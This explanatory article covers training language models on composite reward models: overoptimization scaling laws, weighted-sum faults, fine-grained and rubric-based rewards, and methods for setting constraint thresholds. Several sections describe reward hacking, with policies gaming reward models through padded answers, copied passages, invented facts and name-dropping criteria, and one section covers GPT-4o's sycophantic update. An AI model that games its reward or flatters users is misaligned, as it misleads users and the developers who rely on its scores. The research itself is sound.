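# Constrained optimization of composite reward models in language model training

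## What goes wrong when reward models are added together?

Constrained optimization of composite reward models trains a language model on several scores at once while keeping each score within a limit. Each score measures one quality of a response, such as relevance, safety or brevity. The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. Some of the known faults of this weighted sum come from the addition itself, and others can arise with any score used to train a model.

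### How a language model trains on a reward

A language model generates a response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, which is a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. The model tries responses and receives rewards for them, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. The *reference policy* is the model before this training began.

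The reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number in place of a human judgment. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built theirs from rankings. Human labelers put between four and nine responses to the same prompt in order, and each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse response. For each pair the training loss was

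$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. The difference between two scores then represents the log odds that a labeler would choose the first response over the second.

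Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the two models together. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by labelers, then trained the reward model on labelers' rankings, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the policy's responses. In 2022, labelers preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. The reward model was still imprecise. When tested on labelers whose rankings were not used in training, such models predicted the preferred response about 70 percent of the time. The labelers themselves agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

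Because the reward model is fallible, Ouyang and colleagues also charged the policy for moving away from its starting point. The quantity they maximized, leaving aside an optional term for ordinary text prediction, was the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of movement, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

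Most of the training in this literature uses one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a value function to predict the reward, then raises or lowers the probability of tokens according to their *advantage*, which is how much better the result was than predicted. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added a clipping rule that removes the incentive for an excessively large change in any one update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so it needs no value function. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

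### Overoptimization of a single reward

Developers care about *true quality*, which the reward is meant to measure. In experiments, people can judge it directly, or researchers can estimate it with separate metrics or a stronger reward model. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where a higher reward means higher true quality. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy scores higher on both training prompts and new ones, but the higher score no longer reflects higher true quality. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

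Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

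The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. This happened with PPO and also with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

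Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not the weight of the KL penalty. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, a proxy with the same $\alpha$ and half the $\beta$ therefore allows twice the distance before quality declines. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

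Larger proxies and more preference data both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have, but did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, holds that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given divergence, though it may require more training steps. In both views, the penalty limits how far the model moves overall, whether the movement improves the response or only the score.

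Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the true score were normally distributed and the proxy added independent, normally distributed noise to it, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise. True quality would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues made this argument and concluded that the fall must come from a different kind of noise or some other mechanism. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), gives the usual explanation that strong optimization moves the policy toward kinds of response that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

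Better reward models have not removed the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much true quality a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model the gain over the reference policy can be no larger than

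$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ here the spread of true quality among responses. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the bound, and only more data can.

The peak gold score rises slowly with more data. When Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the peak closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only about 40 percent over that range. The results barely distinguish this curve from a plain logarithm for the smallest proxy, but they clearly rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged model, so their experiments do not show how a policy behaves when reinforcement learning changes it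 step by step.

### The weighted sum

A single reward model also has to trade off conflicting qualities within one score. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem with harmful requests, where the helpful answer differs from the harmless one. They prioritized helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and left the harder design decision to later work.

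A *composite reward* keeps the qualities apart until the last step. Each *component reward* $r_i$ scores one of them, and the composite is

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

from which developers usually subtract a KL penalty as before. With *fixed weights*, they choose $w_1$ to $w_n$ before training and never change them. The arrangement has practical advantages. The components show separately what the policy is doing well or badly, and a developer can retrain or replace one without touching the rest.

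Composite rewards are also used for tasks with correct answers. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, with one reward for correct answers and another for following the required format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But it mixed English and Chinese within a single response and was hard to read, and neither reward addressed these faults. For DeepSeek-R1, they worked on language consistency and added a later stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each added objective has to be balanced against the others.

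*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes three difficulties with fixed weights. First, the weights have to be tuned. The components may have different scales, such as a word-overlap metric that runs from 0 to 1 and a learned preference score with no fixed range, so equal weights need not mean equal influence. Developers therefore try combinations of weights to find the one whose total best matches true quality, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. Second, developers cannot tell from a change in the total which component changed. Third, two components may conflict, as when a safety reward is higher for refusing a request and a helpfulness reward is higher for granting it.

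A version of this problem appeared in a public release in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model markedly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the case does not isolate the effect of the new reward. It is still consistent with adding rewards together, since each new term reduces the share of the existing ones unless someone adjusts the weights.

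No single set of weights works well for every run, because overoptimization makes the best weights depend on how long training lasts. Suppose a policy trains on correctness and politeness, and the politeness reward is a good guide for the first 1,000 updates but misleading afterward. A large weight on politeness does no harm in a run of 1,000 updates, but in a run of 4,000 it pushes the policy far past the range where the reward is useful, and a smaller weight would have worked better. A developer who tunes the weights on short, cheap runs may therefore choose badly for a long one.

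Stopping early is the usual defense against overoptimization, though it is expensive if it requires fresh human ratings throughout the run. It is also harder with a composite reward, because the components stop being useful at different values, which Moskovitz and colleagues call *proxy points*. Suppose that in the same example correctness remains a good guide for all 4,000 updates. Then no single stopping time suits both components, because stopping at 1,000 updates loses three quarters of the useful training on correctness, while continuing to 4,000 keeps raising politeness for 3,000 updates too many.

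### Compensation between components

Even when the component reward models are sound and training stops at a well-chosen time, adding their scores allows *compensation*, in which a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Sum with equal weights of 0.5 | Correctness at least 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | No |

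With equal weights, B scores higher than A even though it is mostly wrong. If the two responses formed a group in GRPO, their average reward would be 0.60. B would be above that average and A below it, so the update would make the polished wrong answer more likely and the plain correct one less likely. Requiring each response to score at least 0.6 on correctness reverses the result, because A meets that minimum and B fails it regardless of style.

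Giving correctness more than about 58 percent of the total weight would also put A ahead, but as long as style has any weight, a higher style score can still make up for some loss of correctness. For example, with a weight of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on style, a response that scores 0.5 on correctness and 1.0 on style beats A by 0.70 to 0.62, even though it also falls below the floor. With a floor on correctness, no style score can make up for falling below it.

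There are three kinds of alternatives to fixed weights. Constraints require a component to reach, match or stay below a set value, called a *threshold*. They are commonly enforced with a Lagrange multiplier, a learned weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once the policy meets it. Gates count one reward only if the response meets another condition. For example, a gate can withhold the reward for style unless the answer is correct. Adaptive weights keep the sum but change the weights during training, based on each component's progress.

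## What is gained by scoring each kind of error separately?

A single overall score avoids the problems of adding scores together, but it carries little information about a long response. Suppose an answer has six sentences, one false and another off topic. A rater comparing this answer with another must weigh the faults of both, but records only which answer is better. A reward model trained on such comparisons gives the policy one number for all six sentences, without showing which ones lowered it.

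In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested more specific feedback by training one reward model for each type of error and giving most of the rewards partway through the response instead of at its end. A reward is *dense* when it arrives at many points in a response and *sparse* when it arrives only once.

### Marking errors by type

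The main experiments used long-form question answering, in which a model uses Wikipedia passages to answer a question in several sentences. The questions were ambiguous, so a good answer had to supply some context. The QA-Feedback dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by current standards, on human answers to 1,000 of the training questions. They then sampled one answer from the model for each of the other training questions and each development question, and crowd workers marked the errors in these answers.

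Workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that the Wikipedia passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted information missing from the response as a whole. They gave each highlighted span only one label and checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant. Two workers independently annotated each of 300 responses. They often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but usually agreed on whether a sentence or sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) contained one. This agreement determined the unit of text that each reward model would score.

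| Type of error | Unit scored | Agreement between workers | Reward for each unit | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence | 83% | +1 or −1 | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | +1 or −1 | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% | A score with no fixed range | 70.9% |

The accuracy for missing information is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the more complete response the higher score.

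The same workers also compared pairs of responses on overall quality, and Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary preference reward model on their choices. The model predicted the workers' choices only 57.2 percent of the time, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign that overall quality is harder to judge than one specific fault. The figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers generated the pairs for completeness automatically from workers' corrections. Detailed feedback and overall comparisons each took about 6 minutes per question, whereas writing a full answer took about 15.

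### From scores to token-level rewards

Each reward model's score goes to the last token of the text it covers. The reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $K$ is the number of reward models, $L_k$ the number of segments that model $k$ scores, $R_k(x,y,j)$ its score for segment $j$, and $w_k$ its fixed weight. $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. The last term is the usual KL penalty, charged token by token.

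Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose a response has two sentences of two sub-sentences each, only the last sub-sentence is irrelevant, only the second sentence is false, and the completeness score is 0.2. Ignoring the KL penalty, the policy receives 0.3 after the first sub-sentence, 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 at the end of the first sentence, 0.3 after the third sub-sentence, and −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.06 = −0.74 at the end. A sparse reward would give only the total, 0.66. With dense rewards, PPO can raise the probability of the first sentence and lower that of the last few words in the same update.

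A reward's influence depends on its scale and how often it is given, as well as on its weight. In a response with ten sub-sentences and four sentences, relevance, which is scored per sub-sentence, can contribute anything from −3 to +3. Factual accuracy, which is scored per sentence, can contribute only −2 to +2, even though it has the larger weight.

### The effect of density alone

A separate experiment on toxic language had only one type of error, so it isolates the effect of density. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 web sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, supplied a score $P$ between 0 and 1. In the sparse version, the reward for a response $y$ was $1 - P(y)$. In the dense version, each sentence earned the amount by which it lowered the toxicity of the text so far.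 Added up over the $L$ sentences of a response, these amounts cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[P(y_1 \dots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \dots y_j)\big] = P(\text{empty text}) - P(y)$$

The total equals the sparse reward plus a constant, so both versions rank finished responses in the same order, and only the timing of the reward differs.

The timing of the reward affected both toxicity and fluency. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. This score averaged 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with the sparse reward and 0.081 with the dense one. The dense reward also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps and reduced fluency less. Perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a larger model, was 9.58 originally, 11.75 with the sparse reward and 9.77 with the dense one. GeDi and DExperts,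 two methods that steer a model as it generates, reached toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136, with perplexities above 22.

The experiment used the same detector, Perspective, for both the training reward and the final test, so it cannot show whether the policy exploited the detector's mistakes. The continuations were also at most 48 tokens long, and the dense version had to call the detector separately for every sentence.

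### Results on long answers

In question answering, Wu and colleagues compared a model trained with three separate rewards to the fine-tuned starting model and to a model trained with RLHF on overall preferences. The factual reward model found no error in 74.9 percent of the starting model's sentences, 78.1 percent after preference training and 81.6 percent after training with separate rewards. Preference training lowered the share of sub-sentences with acceptable relevance from 51.3 to 48.2 percent, while training with separate rewards left it at 51.3 percent.

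These scores come from the same reward models that trained the policy, so the human evaluation is better evidence. On 200 test questions, workers found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text with separate rewards than with preference training. They judged the answer from separate rewards more complete in 19.5 percent of cases, less complete in 9.5 percent and equally complete in the rest. Training with separate rewards also produced more factual and complete answers than fine-tuning a model on human answers to every training question.

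Overall preference was much closer. Workers preferred the separately rewarded answer on 30.5 percent of the 200 questions and the preference-trained answer on 24.5 percent, with ties on the remaining 45 percent. Chance could easily produce that margin of 61 wins to 49. Preference training had the advantage of optimizing for exactly this judgment, but fewer errors of each type still did not clearly lead to answers people liked better. The comparison also changed both the type and the density of feedback, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from having several reward models.

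### Competition between error types

The factual reward rose throughout training. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then recovered. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between including only relevant information and including all of it. Extra detail from the passages makes an answer more complete, but the relevance model often marks it as a digression.

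Removing one reward model at a time made the conflict clearer. The results below are for the development questions. The first two columns of scores show the share of text in which the reward model detected no error.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
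| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factual accuracy | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Each reward model curbed a fault that the others would have encouraged. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. Its completeness score nearly tripled, but ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written answer, fell from 44.3 to 38.5. Without the factual reward, the policy answered briefly, ignored the passages and invented many of its facts.

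Small changes in the weights had large effects too. Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 and left the other two alone. On the test questions, relevance rose from 51.3 to 63.7 percent, but factual accuracy dropped from 81.6 to 76.0 percent, close to the starting model's 74.9. Completeness fell from 0.139 to −0.231, below the starting model's −0.053. Lowering the weight to 0.2 made answers longer, more factual and more complete, but less relevant.

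Wu and colleagues present this sensitivity as a benefit, since it lets developers adapt a model to users who want shorter or fuller answers. The researchers chose their weights by grid search, holding the weight on factual accuracy at 0.5, trying values between 0 and 0.5 for the other two, and picking a combination under which all three rewards rose. The objective itself did not require all three to rise. With fixed weights, a developer who wanted more relevant answers could not also require that factual accuracy stay above 80 percent.

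### Rubrics as composite rewards

Collecting error annotations and training a reward model for each type of error takes considerable work for every new task. In 2025, researchers began to replace the trained reward models with a general language model that judges each response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the prompt. Each criterion serves as a component reward, so a composite may have ten or more components, which differ from prompt to prompt.

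Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. In one version the judge decided separately whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted average

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the other version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, which left the weighing to the judge.

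The single score did better overall. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 35.9 percent on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Training on a judge's score without a rubric gave 23.9 percent, or 31.7 percent when the judge could see a reference answer. The importance labels contributed little. In another test, a model trained without them scored 38.8 percent and one trained with them scored 37.2 percent. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. The formula also lets a response make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting four optional ones, which together carry more weight.

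Checklists of yes-or-no questions follow the same approach. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that scores responses on each question, averages the scores weighted by importance, and uses the result to choose the better of two responses for preference training. It was the only method in the comparison to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, it raised the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement from 71.4 to 75.3 percent, while training with two leading reward models lowered that share. One of those reward models did clearly better than the checklist method on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

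*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that unequal scales are also a problem within a rubric when judges return graded scores. If a judge's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a response meets one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another, the first criterion counts four times as much in a plain average.

Standard rubric training also gives less dense feedback than Wu and colleagues' rewards, since it applies one advantage to every token of the response. If a response does better than its group on one criterion and equally worse on another of the same weight, the two cancel and the policy learns nothing from either. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, addressed this by dividing the credit for each criterion among the tokens. They show the model the criterion and measure how much its predictions change at each position, assuming that the positions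 with the largest changes are the relevant ones. This improved results in medicine and science by an average of 4.2 percent over standard rubric training. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses a separate model trained to find the tokens responsible for each criterion. It reports a smaller gain, averaging 2.5 percent in the rate of fully followed instructions. The method added 8.5 percent to the computing time.

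The same trade-off between completeness and relevance occurs with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical prompts with an accurate judge, then asked three stronger models to compare it with the original. These models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6 percent went to checking facts or ruling things out. Answers similarly grew long and complete in Wu and colleagues' run without a relevance reward.

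Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to faults that the rubrics failed to mention. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of it to the weighted sum. In its medical experiments with Qwen3-4B, training raised the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. However, the score on separate physician-written criteria, which assess whether the response makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before any training, adding the name of a relevant item to an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

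Changing the weights left the physicians' score at 25.3, and shortening the answers by 42 percent did not help either. With the wording of the criteria unchanged, having the judge give a single overall score raised the physicians' score to 36.7, and counting each group of criteria only if the response met all of them raised it to 34.9. The way the scores are combined therefore accounts for part of the loss in medicine. More than half of the loss remained under either new way of combining them, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may also be correct.

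## Where does a component reward stop tracking quality?

A constraint on a component reward needs a threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed setting it at the component's *proxy point*, the value beyond which raising the component further lowers true quality. Researchers cannot find the proxy point by inspecting the reward model alone, because it also depends on the policy, the prompts and the other rewards used in training. They therefore have to measure true quality as the policy changes, or find a substitute.

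### Measuring proxy points in dialogue

Moskovitz and colleagues studied one task, in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, read a short stretch of dialogue and wrote the next utterance. The dialogue came from DailyDialog, a dataset of transcripts of human conversations, with about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

Both component rewards compared the model's utterance with the one in the transcript. METEOR measures how much the wording overlaps, counting synonyms as well as exact matches. The intent reward used a classifier that sorts utterances into categories such as informing, asking and directing. The reward was 1 if both utterances fell into the same category and 0 if not, so an average intent score of 0.48 means 48 percent of the model's utterances matched the transcript in intent.

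Human ratings were too expensive, so six other metrics stood in for true quality. Three of them (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) measure overlap with the original text. The other three measure diversity: two count distinct three-word sequences, and one records the maximum length of a response. The evaluation score gives the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{evaluation score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3}{3} + \frac{x_4 + x_5 + x_6}{3}\right)$$

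Here $x_1$ to $x_3$ are the overlap metrics and $x_4$ to $x_6$ the diversity metrics. Moskovitz and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 over the values they observed in training, so the score can rank policies only within this experiment.

To locate the proxy points, they trained GPT-2 with PPO on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with five runs for each reward and no KL penalty. They recorded both rewards and the evaluation score during each run, then plotted the evaluation score against the reward being trained on. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they took the peak as that reward's proxy point. The evaluation score also rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

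### Why two rewards need a joint point

The two proxy points, found in separate runs, may still be the wrong thresholds to use together. Training on METEOR also changes the intent score, so the METEOR value at which quality peaks in that run is best only for the intent score reached at the same point.

Thresholds found by training on one reward at a time can be wrong when training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose quality equals $-(a-2)^2 - (b-2)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are two component rewards. Quality is highest when both equal 2. If training on $a$ alone also raises $b$ half as fast, so that $b = a/2$, quality peaks at $a = 2.4$. Between 2 and 2.4, the benefit of a higher $b$ outweighs the harm of pushing $a$ too far. If training on $b$ alone raises $a$ in the same way, quality peaks at $b = 2.4$, and a developer who used 2.4 for both thresholds would set both too high. If training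 on one reward lowered the other, thresholds found this way would be too low.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore combined the measurements from all ten runs and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to the evaluation score as a function of METEOR and intent. They used the surface's highest point, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, as the pair of thresholds. These thresholds differed from the pair of proxy points found for each reward separately.

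A polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, and it can take absurdly high values where there are no measurements to constrain it. To guard against this, the researchers estimated how densely the measurements covered each part of the map and ignored the surface wherever the density fell below a cutoff. They describe this mask as purely heuristic. Even in the region they kept, the peak was a prediction, since none of the ten runs had reached that point.

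### Testing the thresholds

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained new policies toward these thresholds, using a constrained version of PPO that steers each reward to its threshold while keeping the KL divergence low. They compared thresholds set at the joint proxy point with thresholds 10 percent lower (about 0.21 and 0.43) and 10 percent higher (about 0.25 and 0.53).

Lowering and raising the thresholds both reduced the final evaluation score. With lower thresholds, the score improved faster at first because the policy soon met them and could then reduce its divergence from the reference policy, but the score leveled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, training did little to limit the divergence and pushed both rewards past the range where they were useful. In another comparison, the joint proxy point also gave better results than the two separate proxy points.

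These tests support the fitted surface, since constrained training reached a good policy at a point that no earlier run had visited. Both thresholds changed together, however, so the tests do not show which one mattered more. The same evaluation score was used to choose the thresholds and to judge the results, so it is still unclear whether people would have preferred the resulting dialogue.

### Searching for thresholds in one run

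Finding the joint point took ten training runs, and using it took one more. Each run lasted 128,000 steps, for a total of about 1.4 million. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps, less than a fifth of that total.

The thresholds were chosen with Nelder–Mead search, a 1965 method that looks for a function's maximum by comparing its values at different points, without using gradients. The search keeps one more candidate set of thresholds than there are thresholds. With two thresholds, the three candidate pairs form a triangle (in general, a *simplex*), and each round tries to replace the worst pair with a better one.

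The search first reflects the triangle's worst corner through the midpoint of the other two, to the same distance on the far side. If the new pair is the best so far, the search also tests the point twice as far from the midpoint in the same direction. If the new pair is no improvement, the search tests the point halfway between the midpoint and the old corner, and if that fails too, it shrinks the whole triangle halfway toward its best corner. For example, suppose the worst pair is 0.16 for METEOR and 0.46 for intent, and the others are (0.18, 0.44) and (0.20, 0.46), so their midpoint is (0.19, 0.45). Reflection gives (0.22, 0.44), going twice as far gives (0.25, 0.43), and the halfway point is (0.175, 0.455).

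Each new pair costs training time, because the policy has to reach the proposed thresholds before anyone can evaluate it. Three measures kept the cost down:

- The starting triangle lay close to the untrained policy's own scores. Pairs drawn from the whole range often demanded combinations the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.
- No pair could use more than one eighth of the run, or 32,000 steps. If the policy had not reached the thresholds by then, the search recorded the evaluation score at whatever point the policy had reached.
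- If the search proposed a pair within 5 percent of one the policy had already reached, it reused the earlier score.

These shortcuts make the search less precise. When a trial runs out of steps, its recorded score is for reward values other than the ones proposed. Because scores are reused, the search also cannot distinguish thresholds less than 5 percent apart, and a shift of 10 percent was enough to hurt the results.

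The one-run search still produced a strong final policy, and its triangles moved much as the fitted surface predicted. One run stopped at a local maximum, a point higher than its surroundings but lower than the surface's best point, which other runs found. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the starting triangle had a fair chance of already containing a reasonable pair. A task with a wider range or more rewards would be a harder test.

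### The need for a measure of quality

All of these procedures need some measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that a developer with enough money could occasionally pause training and ask people to rate the responses. They avoided that expense by using an evaluation score, but they chose its six metrics so that overoptimization would occur with both rewards, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows how to find a proxy point where one exists, but not how often ordinary reward models reach one in training or how sharply quality falls afterward.

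Surface fitting becomes much harder with more components. A polynomial of degree 10 has 286 coefficients with three components, 1,001 with four and 184,756 with ten, a common number of criteria in a rubric. Each training run provides measurements along only one path through this larger space. Nelder–Mead search needs just one more starting candidate for each added component, but it must explore more directions in the same number of steps.

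The problem is simpler when one number controls how strongly a method optimizes. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) looked for the best $n$ in best-of-n sampling. They replaced each proxy score with its percentile $u$ among the reference policy's responses, written as a number from 0 to 1. If $q(u)$ is the true quality at percentile $u$, average quality stops rising at the value of $n$ for which

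$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The left side is the rate at which average quality changes as $n$ grows. The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation numerically, using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. For example, if $q(u) = u - \tfrac{1}{2}u^{20}$, quality rises until about the 89th percentile and then falls. Average quality is 0.48 with one sample, peaks at 0.75 with eight and drops to 0.57 with 100.

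Khalaf and colleagues state that average quality can change direction at most once, whatever the true reward. This holds when quality rises and then falls across the percentiles, as in the example, but not for every true reward. If quality is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles and again above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.31 for $n = 1$, 0.42 for $n = 3$, 0.20 for $n = 10$ and almost 1 for $n = 1{,}000$. A search that assumes a single peak could settle on the wrong $n$.

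A test of the method used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, and a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. Where quality rose and then fell, the tuned settings stopped at the peak. If a proxy conflicts with quality over its whole range, the best choice is to leave the reference policy unchanged.

Human ratings collected before training can also help. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast how much human-rated quality will improve at a KL divergence of $K$:

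$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted after the fact, but here both coefficients come from items that several people have already rated. $A$ depends on how closely the proxy score and the human ratings vary together. $B$ corrects for curvature in that relationship and for skew in the proxy scores. For example, a developer could use 300 rated items to decide whether to generate 1,000 more and select among them with a reward model.

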